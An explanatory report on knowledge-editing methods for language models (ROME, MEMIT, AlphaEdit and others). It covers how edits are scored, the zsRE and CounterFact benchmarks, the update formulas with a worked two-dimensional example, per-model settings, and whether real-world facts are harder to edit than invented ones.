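# Do knowledge-editing methods for language models work on real-world facts?

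## What does it mean to edit a fact in a language model, and how is success scored?

Knowledge editing is a group of techniques for changing individual facts in a language model after training. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. What it can state about the world depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so some of the model's answers become outdated as elections, transfers and resignations change the facts. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) set out the task formally in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* and gave heads of state and country populations as typical facts that become outdated.

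Retraining a model on newer text could update its facts, but this is too expensive to justify for a handful of changes, and few organisations can afford it. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on just the new fact, costs little. But Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* that a model fine-tuned on one example tends to overfit, so it fails to give the new answer when the question is rephrased, and its answers to unrelated questions change.

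Editing methods are meant to be more precise while using a similar amount of compute. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact in the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL in about two seconds on one graphics card. ROME changes the model's weights, so the edited model runs no slower than the original. Some other editing methods leave the weights unchanged and store the new facts separately or put them in the prompt.

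### From request to test question

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (United Kingdom, head of government, Theresa May). An edit is a request to replace the object, here with Boris Johnson, while keeping the subject and relation the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes modifying a fact the model already holds from injecting one it lacks. Updating the head of government is normally a modification.

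Mitchell and colleagues made this edit on T5-small, a small question-answering model. Before the edit, the model answered "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with Theresa May. The editor was given that question and the desired answer, computed a change to the weights (methods differ in how they do this) and applied it. The model then answered Boris Johnson. It gave the same answer to "Who is the UK PM?", a wording the editor had not been given. Johnson left office in 2022, so the edited answer is now out of date too.

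Another edit in the same demonstration went less well. After the researchers changed the model's answer for the president of Mexico from Enrique Peña Nieto to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, it also named López Obrador as vice president.

### Four criteria

Those follow-up questions belong to different tests. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the definitions that most later work uses. Here, $f$ is the original model, $f'$ is the edited one, $x_e$ is the prompt of the edit and $y_e$ is the new answer.

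Reliability, called efficacy in some papers, is the share of edits for which the edited model's top answer to the original prompt is the new answer, that is, $\arg\max_y f'(y \mid x_e) = y_e$. For example, if the edit request used the question "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", the edited model is tested on that same question.

Generalization is the same share over paraphrases of the prompt, such as "Who is the UK PM?"

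Locality, or specificity, means that an edit doesn't change the model's answers to unrelated questions. For example, "What sports team does Messi play for?" should get the same answer as before, so $f'(x) = f(x)$, even if that answer was wrong. De Cao and colleagues defend this choice because people who run a model in production may have analysed and tested its predictions at length and don't want them to change.

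Other papers score locality as plain accuracy on unrelated questions, which can give a very different number. For the method MEMIT on the model GPT-J, Yao and colleagues report a locality of 99.6% on the question set zsRE. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, reports 26.6% after far more edits. Both figures mean that the edits did almost no damage. The 26.6% is an accuracy, and the unedited model reaches only 27.0% on the same questions.

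Portability, the most demanding of the four, measures whether the model uses the new fact in inferences. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of an edit to the US president, after which the model should also answer correctly when asked which party the current president belongs to. A question about party would not test the British edit, since May and Johnson are both Conservatives. A better question would be "In which city was the UK prime minister born?" (New York, in Johnson's case). Yao and colleagues, who introduced the metric, used three kinds of question. On GPT-J, ROME scored 37% when the question used another name for the subject, 46% when it reversed the relation, and 51% when it required one further step of reasoning. Its reliability on the same model was above 99%.

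ROME's inventors note that an edit works in one direction only, which is consistent with the low score in the reverse direction. Changing both "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and its converse takes two edits. Cohen and colleagues call the wider set of implied changes ripple effects. For example, if Lionel Messi changes teams, the league he plays in and the country he lives in may also change.

### One edit at a time, or many

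In single editing, the default procedure, the researcher changes one fact, runs the test questions, and restores the model's original weights before moving on to the next fact. Even if the test covers 10,000 facts, the model never carries more than one edit at a time. In batch editing, the researcher applies many edits at once and then runs the test questions. MEMIT was designed for batch editing and has been used to edit 10,000 facts at once.

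Sequential editing applies edits one after another without undoing any, so each edit changes weights that earlier edits have already altered. This comes closest to how a model in use would be maintained. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song et al., 2026) therefore tests the model after the last edit on all the facts edited so far, and counts an early edit as a failure if a later one has erased it.

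### zsRE: questions from a knowledge base

Most studies of knowledge editing use one or both of two test sets. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) created the older one, zsRE, in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* to train systems that extract facts from text, not to test editing. They took relations from Wikidata, a public database of triples, and showed crowd workers four sentences for each, with the subject masked and the answer underlined. The workers wrote matching questions, such as "What is x's alma mater?" After checking, 1,192 question templates for 120 relations remained, and filling in the names produced more than 30 million examples.

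De Cao and colleagues turned this into an editing test. As new answers they took the runners-up among a model's own predictions, and they produced paraphrases by machine-translating the questions into another language and back. Mitchell and colleagues added an unrelated question to each entry. In the version that the ROME paper uses, the new answer is simply the true one. One entry reads:

- edit: "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", answer 1958;
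- paraphrase: "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?";
- unrelated question: when the Wave Hill walk-off ended, answer 16 August 1975.

The paraphrase shows what back-translation can do to a question. Commissioning a tank and launching one are arguably different events.

A true or likely answer can be a poor edit target because the model may already give it before any edit. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that an unedited Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 37% on zsRE. An editing method gets credit for those correct answers without having taught the model anything.

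### CounterFact: false on purpose

The ROME paper also introduced CounterFact to remove that drawback. It cites Hase and colleagues' observation that the usual benchmarks make editing look easier than it is, because the new answers are often ones the model already rated as likely. CounterFact avoids this by using false answers. For example, no ordinary training text places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, so if the model says Rome after the edit, the edit is almost certainly the reason.

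The set has 21,919 records. Each takes a true triple from ParaRel, an existing collection of facts with hand-written sentence templates, and replaces its object with a false one from another triple with the same relation, so that one city replaces another, for example. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It contains the prompt to edit ("The headquarters of Gazi University is in"), two paraphrases, and ten prompts about neighbours, meaning other organisations with headquarters in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. It also contains openings for free text, such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by".

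The neighbours test locality much more strictly than zsRE's random questions do. An edit that made the model answer "Glasgow" for anything Turkish would pass the random question about the Wave Hill walk-off but fail on the Red Crescent, which is a neighbour.

### What counts as success on CounterFact

The original CounterFact score does not require the model to produce the new answer. With $p$ for the prompt, $o^*$ for the new, false object and $o^c$ for the old, correct one, an edit succeeds if

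$$P(o^* \mid p) > P(o^c \mid p).$$

The efficacy score is the share of edits that meet this condition. The same condition applies to paraphrases, and the inequality is reversed for neighbours.

This test compares only two answers, but a model writing an answer chooses from its whole vocabulary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the edit the model gives Glasgow a probability of 2%, Ankara 1% and Istanbul 30%. The edit passes because Glasgow is more probable than Ankara, yet when asked where the university has its headquarters, the model will most likely answer "Istanbul".

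A small change in probabilities can also be enough to pass this test, because in unedited GPT-2 XL the correct object leads the false one by only 4.8 percentage points on average. Meng and colleagues therefore report the margins as well as the pass rates. After a ROME edit, the new object leads by an average of 97.9 points on the edited prompt, which leaves little probability for any other answer. Under paraphrase, 96.4% of cases pass, but the average lead is 62.7 points. MEND, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, passes on the edited prompt in 99.1% of cases, but its average lead under paraphrase is only 12.2 points.

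A model can score well on this measure even when it no longer writes usable text. After 10,000 counterfactual edits to GPT-J, a fine-tuning baseline in the MEMIT paper reached an efficacy of 99.4%, slightly above MEMIT's 98.9%. The baseline's fluency score, which drops when text repeats itself, had fallen from 622 to 294, and the paper describes the result as complete generation failure.

A stricter test checks whether the model's top answer is the edited one. The ROME and MEMIT papers use this test on zsRE, and *EAMET* (2025) uses it on a set of recent real-world facts. The test is still less strict than letting the model write freely if the scorer supplies the correct opening tokens of the answer, a practice called teacher forcing.

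### The near-perfect scores

By these measures, the weight-editing methods seemed to have nearly solved the problem. The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded on the edited prompt itself.

| Method and model | Edits | zsRE | CounterFact | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | single | 99.8 | 100.0 | Meng and colleagues, ROME paper |
| ROME, GPT-J | single | 99.2 | 99.8 | Yao and colleagues |
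| MEMIT, GPT-J | batch of 10,000 | 96.7 | 98.9 | Meng and colleagues, MEMIT paper |
| AlphaEdit, Llama-3 8B | 2,000 in sequence | 94.5 | 98.9 | Fang and colleagues |

This report examines whether these numbers hold, and for the older methods they already no longer do. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) tested ten editing methods on sequential edits and found success rates close to zero for ROME, MEMIT and MEND. Ren and colleagues now describe "seemingly perfect" updates that appear under specific evaluation protocols.

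Such results differ in the kind of fact, the way of scoring and the number of edits, and papers often change more than one of these at once. The facts in zsRE and CounterFact were not chosen because they had changed since a model's training, so a high score on either set is at best indirect evidence that a method can handle a real change, such as a new prime minister. Cohen and colleagues do separate recent Wikidata facts from invented ones. Some ways of scoring can miss severe damage to the model, as the fine-tuning baseline shows. The number of edits can also sharply lower a method's score when the kind of fact and the scoring stay the same. On zsRE with GPT-J, ROME scores 99.2% for single edits, compared with 56.4% after 2,000 edits in sequence, in tests by Fang and colleagues.

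## How do the editing methods work, and which of their settings belong to one model?

Most of the near-perfect scores came from locate-then-edit methods, which include ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Each method picks one or more layers that seem to hold a fact, then uses a formula to compute the weight change that replaces the fact. The formula uses statistics measured on one model and several numbers that a researcher chooses by hand, and some of these have to change when the model changes.

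### The feed-forward layer as a key-value memory

All of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of a text into a vector, the token's hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT-2 XL and 28 in GPT-J. Each layer $l$ adds two vectors to the hidden state $h$:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}.$$

The first, $a^{l}$, comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The second, $m^{l}$, comes from a feed-forward network (or MLP), which processes each token's hidden state separately.

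The feed-forward network has two weight matrices. The first, together with a nonlinear function, expands the hidden state into a longer vector $k$. The second, $W$, converts that vector into the output, $m = Wk$. Locate-then-edit methods change only $W$. Building on an observation by Geva and colleagues, Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a memory. The vector $k$ is a key that stands for the subject, say the Space Needle, and the output is a value $v$ that carries what the model has stored about it, such as its being in Seattle. (Attention has "keys" and "values" of its own, which are unrelated.)

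The columns of a matrix $K$ are the keys already in the memory, and the columns of $V$ are their values. The method assumes that training has found the $W$ that minimizes the total squared error between $WK$ and $V$. $WK$ cannot match $V$ exactly, because ordinary text produces far more distinct keys than a key has dimensions. Every stored association therefore shares its weights with others, so any edit risks disturbing them.

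### Causal tracing: how ROME chose its layer

To decide which layer to edit, Meng and colleagues ran the same prompt through GPT-2 XL three times, a procedure they call causal tracing.

1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers record every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
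3. In the third run, they add the noise again but put back one clean hidden state, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state must carry much of what the model needs for the answer.

They repeated this for 1,000 facts that the model knew. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points, from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single hidden state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15 (counting from 0), recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the feed-forward outputs around that place recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. These results pointed to the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, when the model processes the last token of the subject.

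ROME edits layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, near the centre of this effect. Its default for GPT-J is layer 5. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls the chosen token and layer the decisive token and the decisive layer.

There is only limited evidence that a single layer is responsible, because restoring one feed-forward output on its own had almost no effect. The 6.6 points come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. The last token of the subject isn't always the decisive one, since for "Windows Media Player" the model retrieves the manufacturer at the word "Windows".

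The best layer also depends on the editing method. Meng and colleagues searched for the best layer for plain fine-tuning and chose layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J, both far from where ROME edits. The best depth also varies between models. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, a study of editing on Llama-3, found that editing earlier layers than expected may work better. Editing a new model therefore requires at least a fresh trace, and preferably a test of several layers.

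### ROME: finding the key and the value

Suppose the edit is to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME first needs the key $k_*$ that the model produces for "Space Needle" at the chosen layer. The same subject gives slightly different keys in different contexts, so ROME runs the model on texts that end in the subject's name but have different openings, and averages the keys at the name's last token. Meng and colleagues used twenty short openings that the model had generated. Leaving the openings out lowered the overall editing score from 89.2 to 86.1.

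The next step is to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model say "Paris". No formula gives this vector, so ROME searches for it by gradient descent, a procedure that improves a guess in small steps. The weights stay fixed during the search. ROME overwrites the layer's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector $z$ and adjusts $z$ to minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{m:=z}\left(o^* \mid x_j + p\right) \; + \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{m:=z}(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\right).$$

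Here $p$ is the edit prompt, $x_j$ is one of the random openings and $o^*$ is the new object. The first term is small when the model gives "Paris" a high probability. The second term compares the model's predictions for the prompt $p'$, "Space Needle is a", before and after the change. It is meant to preserve the prediction that the Space Needle is a tower while the edit changes the predicted city.

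The second term doesn't always work. After a ROME edit that credited the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL described the game as a long-time standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift, and they saw less of it in the larger GPT-J.

On GPT-2 XL, the search runs for at most 20 steps with a learning rate of 0.5 and stops earlier if the objective falls below 0.05. The learning rate controls how far each step moves $z$. The size of a useful step depends on the size of the model's internal vectors, so a learning rate that suits one model may be too large or too small for another.

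### ROME: inserting the fact

With $k_*$ and $v_*$ in hand, ROME looks for a new matrix $W'$ that returns exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise fits the old associations as well as possible:

$$\min_{W'} \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k_* = v_*.$$

The solution takes a few lines. The old matrix is already the best fit to the old pairs, so it satisfies the usual least-squares condition

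$$WKK^{T} = VK^{T}.$$

For the new problem, a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ enforces the constraint. Setting the derivative of $\tfrac12\|W'K-V\|^2 - \Lambda^{T}(W'k_*-v_*)$ to zero gives

$$W'KK^{T} = VK^{T} + \Lambda k_*^{T}.$$

Subtracting the first condition from the second removes $V$, the values that nobody can observe:

$$(W'-W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^{T}, \qquad C = KK^{T}.$$

Since $C$ is symmetric, multiplying by its inverse yields the update

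$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}.$$

Only $\Lambda$ is still unknown. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ and using $W'k_* = v_*$ gives

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}.$$

The numerator is the difference between the value the layer should return and the one it returns now. The change to $W$ is one column times one row, which is a rank-one matrix, hence the name Rank-One Model Editing.

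The matrix $C$ is the uncentred covariance of the keys, which shows which directions in key space are common. The keys from the model's training are not available, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ by running Wikipedia articles through GPT-2 XL and collecting 100,000 keys from ordinary tokens. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shrinks the update along common directions and allows a larger one along rare directions, where it interferes with fewer facts.

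Each layer of each model has its own $C$, since the keys are that layer's internal vectors. A matrix from another model would often have the wrong dimensions and stop the program with an error. A matrix with the right dimensions that describes other keys is more dangerous, because it wouldn't cause that error. This could happen with two versions of the same model.

### A worked example in two dimensions

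Take a layer with two-dimensional keys and values, and let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Before the edit, the layer returns every key unchanged. According to the covariance matrix, keys along the first axis, such as $(1,0)$, are more common than keys along the second, such as $(0,1)$. The edit is meant to make the layer return $(1,3)$ for the key $(1,1)$.

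The layer now returns $Wk_* = (1,1)$, so the missing part is $v_* - Wk_* = (0,2)$. Next, $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25,\,1)$, and the denominator is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$. Dividing gives $\Lambda = (0,\,1.6)$, and therefore

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&2.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited layer returns $(1,\,3)$ for $k_*$, as intended. It returns $(1,\,0.4)$ for the common key $(1,0)$, a shift of 0.4. The rare key $(0,1)$ shifts by 1.6, so most of the disturbance affects the rare key, where it does less harm.

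Now suppose that someone uses the identity matrix for $C$ by mistake, which amounts to treating all directions as equally common. The same steps give

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edit still succeeds, because this matrix also returns $(1,3)$ for $k_*$. But the common key $(1,0)$ now shifts by 1.0, two and a half times as much as before. The total squared disturbance, weighted by how common each direction is, rises from 3.2 to 5.0.

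The constraint $W'k_* = v_*$ holds for any invertible covariance matrix $C$, even an incorrect one, so testing only the edited prompt can't reveal a bad $C$. The damage appears only in answers about other subjects, and possibly in the model's writing.

Multiplying $C$ by a constant doesn't change a ROME edit, because the factor cancels between $\Lambda$ and $C^{-1}k_*$. ROME therefore depends only on the proportions in $C$, while MEMIT also depends on its overall scale.

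### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

ROME's constraint covers one fact. To insert thousands at once, Meng and colleagues dropped the exact constraint in MEMIT and put the new pairs into the same least-squares sum as the old ones. With the new keys as the columns of $K_1$, the new values as those of $M_1$, and the old pairs in $K_0$ and $M_0$, the problem is

$$\min_{W'} \; \|W'K_0 - M_0\|^2 + \|W'K_1 - M_1\|^2.$$

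The same kind of algebra as before gives the change to the weights:

$$\Delta = RK_1^{T}\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T}\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - WK_1, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^{T}].$$

Each column of $R$ is the difference between the wanted and present values for one fact. The average $\mathbb{E}[kk^{T}]$ comes from sample text, as in ROME. The researcher has to choose $\lambda$, which sets the weight of the old associations relative to the new ones.

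In the two-dimensional example, with $\mathbb{E}[kk^{T}] = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ and $\lambda = 1$, MEMIT carries out about 56% of ROME's change. The layer returns 2.11 instead of 3 for the edited key, and the common key shifts by 0.22 instead of 0.4. For a single edit the two updates always point in the same direction and differ only in size. The share that MEMIT carries out is

$$\frac{s}{\lambda + s}, \qquad s = k_*^{T}\,\mathbb{E}[kk^{T}]^{-1}k_*,$$

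which is $1.25/2.25$ here. A smaller $\lambda$ brings the result closer to ROME's.

Meng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 15,000 for GPT-J, which would freeze the toy layer almost completely. Keys in a real layer have far more dimensions. The average of $s$ over the sample text equals the number of dimensions in a key, which is 16,384 for GPT-J, so an ordinary key would get a little over half of its requested change at that setting. The fraction is different at the same $\lambda$ if a layer's keys have a different number of dimensions or the edited subjects are rarer in the sample text.

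When Meng and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on GPT-J, higher values better preserved the model's fluency and its answers about other subjects, but fewer edits succeeded. The combined score was highest when $\lambda$ was about 10,000.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues chose layers 3 to 8 using a variant of causal tracing that freezes the feed-forward outputs and measures how much of the recovery disappears. To make an edit, MEMIT first uses gradient descent to find a vector $\delta$ that makes the model give the new answer when added to the subject's hidden state at layer 8. It then updates layer 3, which is meant to supply one sixth of $\delta$. Because this update changes the keys in later layers, MEMIT runs the model again before updating layer 4 to supply one fifth of what is still missing. It continues this way up to layer 8, where the update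 is meant to supply all of the remainder.

A cap keeps the length of $\delta$ below three quarters of the length of the original hidden state on GPT-J, and below three tenths on the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX. If the cap is too loose, the search can find a vector that forces the answer regardless of its other effects, but a tight cap may leave no vector that produces the answer.

In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, spreading the change over several layers improved success, paraphrase scores and locality. Editing late feed-forward layers or attention worked considerably worse. For a handful of facts, ROME's edits still hold up better under paraphrase, which Meng and colleagues attribute to its exact constraint.

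### AlphaEdit: changing only what the old keys don't use

In MEMIT, old and new associations compete inside one sum. Fang and colleagues remove the competition in AlphaEdit by allowing only changes that leave the old keys alone. A change $\Delta$ has no effect on them if $\Delta K_0 = 0$, because then

$$(W+\Delta)K_0 = WK_0.$$

Such a $\Delta$ lies in the left null space of $K_0$. To find this space, AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{T}$, which are perpendicular directions. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue measures how strongly the old keys extend along it. Where the eigenvalue is zero, a change along that direction doesn't affect the outputs for the old keys. If the columns of $\hat U$ are these zero-eigenvalue directions, multiplying a proposed change by $P = \hat U\hat U^{T}$ keeps only the part along them.

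The new objective no longer needs a term for the old knowledge:

$$\min_{\Delta} \; \|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2.$$

The first term asks for the new values, and the second keeps the change small. The third protects the keys $K_p$ of facts edited earlier, which matters in sequential editing. With $R = V_1 - WK_1$, the solution is

$$\Delta P = RK_1^{T}P\left(K_pK_p^{T}P + K_1K_1^{T}P + I\right)^{-1}.$$

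In practice eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if its eigenvalue is below $10^{-2}$. Old keys have small components in those directions, so the protection is approximate. The threshold is also a setting that ROME and MEMIT don't have.

The two-dimensional example shows how much depends on the threshold. The eigenvalues of $C$ are 4 and 1, so with a threshold of $10^{-2}$ neither direction is free. $P$ is then zero, and AlphaEdit can't change anything. With a threshold of 2, the second direction becomes free and the result is

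$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The output for the common key $(1,0)$ doesn't change. The edited key returns $(1,2)$, halfway to the target, because the second term of the objective penalizes the size of the change. Raising the threshold to 5 would let the edit use both directions and leave the common key unprotected.

An eigenvalue threshold of $10^{-2}$ is stricter for some models than for others. If a model's keys are ten times as long, its eigenvalues are a hundred times as large, and the same threshold leaves less room for edits. Scaling $K_0K_0^{T}$ differently, for instance by averaging over the sample instead of summing, also changes the eigenvalues. So the threshold and the covariance matrix have to match each other as well as the model.

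*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are closely related. It puts a weight $\lambda_1$ on fitting the new pairs and a weight $\lambda_2$ on preserving the old ones. MEMIT uses finite values for both. As $\lambda_1$ goes to infinity, the solution must fit the new pairs exactly, as in ROME. As $\lambda_2$ goes to infinity, the solution can only use the null space, as in AlphaEdit.

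The default $\lambda_2$ values for MEMIT and AlphaEdit can't be meaningfully compared or swapped, because they weight different terms. Liu, Liu and colleagues list 15,000 for MEMIT and 10 for AlphaEdit. MEMIT's value multiplies the key covariance, while AlphaEdit's multiplies the identity matrix and only limits the size of the change.

### Fine-tuning and learned editors

Fine-tuning can also target one layer. The constrained version in the ROME paper trains a single feed-forward matrix on the new fact and, after every step, clamps each weight to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Meng and colleagues tuned $\varepsilon$ separately for each model, choosing $5\times10^{-4}$ for GPT-2 XL and $5\times10^{-5}$ for GPT-J.

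FT-M, another variant, also trains one feed-forward layer. It computes the training error only on the target answer, so the model learns to produce "Paris" after the prompt but isn't trained to predict the prompt itself. FT-M needs no key covariance and no separate search for a value vector. But its objective does not protect other keys, so limiting the damage depends on the choice of layer, the learning rate and the number of steps.

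MEND trains small auxiliary networks to improve the gradient that fine-tuning on the new fact would use, meaning the direction in which each weight should move. For a single training example, this gradient breaks down into products of two vectors, which are much smaller than the full weight matrix. The networks take these vectors as input and return an improved update, usually for several of the last layers. An edit then takes about a tenth of a second, compared with two seconds for ROME, but the networks first need hours or days of training. They are trained on one model's gradients, so another model needs its own set.

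### Methods that leave the weights alone

SERAC, IKE, GRACE and WISE store new facts outside the model's original weights. For each question, they must check whether a stored fact applies.

SERAC keeps the edits in a separate memory and trains a classifier to compare each question with them. If the question falls within the scope of an edit, a second, smaller model answers using that edit. Otherwise the original model answers.

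IKE (in-context knowledge editing) puts the new fact into the prompt, together with worked examples of how to use such facts. The model's weights don't change, so the result depends on how well the model follows examples in its prompt. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested IKE on 10,000 CounterFact edits. It succeeded on 100% of the edited prompts with Llama-3 8B, 75% with GPT-J and 61% with GPT-2 XL. The longer prompts also slow inference. On Llama-3, IKE took 1.28 seconds per edit, compared with 0.32 for a method that changes the weights.

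GRACE stores a list of key-value pairs, called a codebook, for one layer of the model. When the layer's activation is close enough to a stored key, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the matching value. In the same tests on Llama-3, it succeeded on 100% of the edited prompts but only 13.8% of paraphrases. A rephrased question produces a different activation, which may not be close to any stored key. Widening the matching distance should catch more paraphrases, but it could also catch unrelated questions.

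WISE trains an extra set of weights on the edits and, for each question, uses either these weights or the original layer. On Llama-3, it answered 22.5% of paraphrases, more than GRACE, but its locality was lower, at 15.8% compared with 21.6%. Liu, Liu and colleagues attribute the lower locality to the added weights interfering with answers to unrelated questions.

All of these methods have some settings that depend on the model. GRACE and WISE still need a layer to attach to, and the distance used to match activations depends on how large those activations are. But a poor choice in GRACE doesn't change the original weights, so removing the codebook restores the original model.

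### What has to be set anew for each model

Locate-then-edit software relies on files made for particular models. According to the documentation for EasyEdit, an editing toolkit from the developer group zjunlp, users start ROME by loading a settings file for one model, such as "llama-7b.yaml". AlphaEdit's code includes a settings file and a ready-made covariance matrix for Llama-3 8B Instruct. A researcher who moves to a model without such files has to produce them. Ren and colleagues could not get AlphaEdit to work on Llama-2 or Mistral, even with its original code.

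Prompt format is the easiest setting to overlook because it often doesn't appear in the settings file. The ROME and MEMIT papers use unfinished sentences as editing prompts, such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". An Instruct model, which is further trained to follow requests, normally receives a question wrapped in special markers. Tokens before the subject can change its key, and markers between the question and the answer can change the inserted value's effect on the output. ROME uses random openings to make the key less sensitive to context, but these openings are ordinary text. An edit made in one format therefore needs testing in the format users will see.

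The table's values for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX come from Meng and colleagues, except for GPT-J's null-space threshold, which comes from Fang and colleagues, as do the values for Llama-3 8B. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) provides the values for an earlier LLaMA model, on which it ran MEMIT for comparison. Across the models, MEMIT's regularization weight ranges from 4,000 to 20,000, and its norm limit from 0.3 to 0.9.

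| Setting | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX | LLaMA and Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited layers | 3–8 | 6–10 | LLaMA: 5–10; Llama-3: 4–8 |
| Key covariance and its sample text | 100,000 samples of Wikitext | 50,000 samples of Wikitext | LLaMA: 100,000 samples of Wikitext; Llama-3: own matrix, from Wikipedia |
| Optimization steps and learning rate for the value | 25 steps, 0.5 | 20 steps, 0.5 | LLaMA: 25 steps, 0.5; Llama-3: 25 steps, 0.1 |
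| Norm limit, as a share of the hidden state's length | 0.75 | 0.3 | LLaMA: 0.9 |
| Regularization weight λ | 15,000 | 20,000 | LLaMA: 4,000; Llama-3: 15,000 |
| Null-space threshold (AlphaEdit only) | 0.01 | not tested | Llama-3: 0.01 |
| Prompt format | plain text | plain text | plain text for base models; chat format for Instruct versions in normal use |

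## How do real facts differ from synthetic edits?

The update formulas of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit contain keys and values, but no term that depends on whether the new fact is true. They therefore handle a real change, such as Rishi Sunak becoming the UK's head of government, in the same way as a made-up one, such as the Eiffel Tower moving to Rome. If real facts are harder or easier to edit, the cause must be something outside the formulas, such as what the model already knows or what else changed at the same time.

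For years, researchers had little chance to notice a difference because few test sets contained real changes. *FAME* (Zeng, Shan and colleagues, 2024) compares four earlier sets and marks only one as having true targets. That set, MQuAKE-T, has about 1,800 items covering six relations. The FAME set has 128,000 items from Wikidata and DBpedia, two public knowledge bases. Real-world records can contain errors, a problem that invented facts don't have. When Zeng and colleagues checked 100 of their triples by hand, 96 were correct.

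### The case that real facts are no harder

The fairest comparison keeps the model, methods and scoring the same and changes only the facts. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) makes this comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using two datasets that originated with Cohen and colleagues. WikiData-recent contains triples added to Wikidata after July 2022, while WikiData-counterfact contains false facts about popular subjects.

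ROME succeeded on 97.2% of the recent facts and 98.6% of the false ones, and MEMIT on 97.1% and 98.1%. FT-M reached 100% on both. MEND did much better on the recent facts (95.8%) than on the false ones (80.0%). *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 97.4% for ROME in a separate run on WikiData-recent.

Under standard scoring, a fact is not hard to edit just because it is real. Most research on the differences between real and synthetic edits dates from 2023 and 2024 and used models from that time or earlier, such as GPT-J. Its percentages are a poor guide to current models, but its comparisons between kinds of edit are still informative.

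### The model may already know the new fact

Huang and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B before any edit. It already scored 47.4% on WikiData-recent, 37.5% on zsRE and 61.4% on WikiBio, a set of corrections to machine-written biographies. The score on "recent" facts may be high because WikiData-recent uses the date a fact was entered in the database, and a fact can be years old before someone adds it to Wikidata.

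As on zsRE, this prior knowledge makes editing look easier than it is. FT-L, which fine-tunes a single layer under a constraint, scored 56.3% on WikiData-recent, only nine points higher than the unedited model.

ROME's 97.4% on this set is more convincing because the high starting score can't account for it. The model got 52.6% of the answers wrong before editing and 2.6% wrong afterward, so ROME must have corrected at least 95% of the initial errors.

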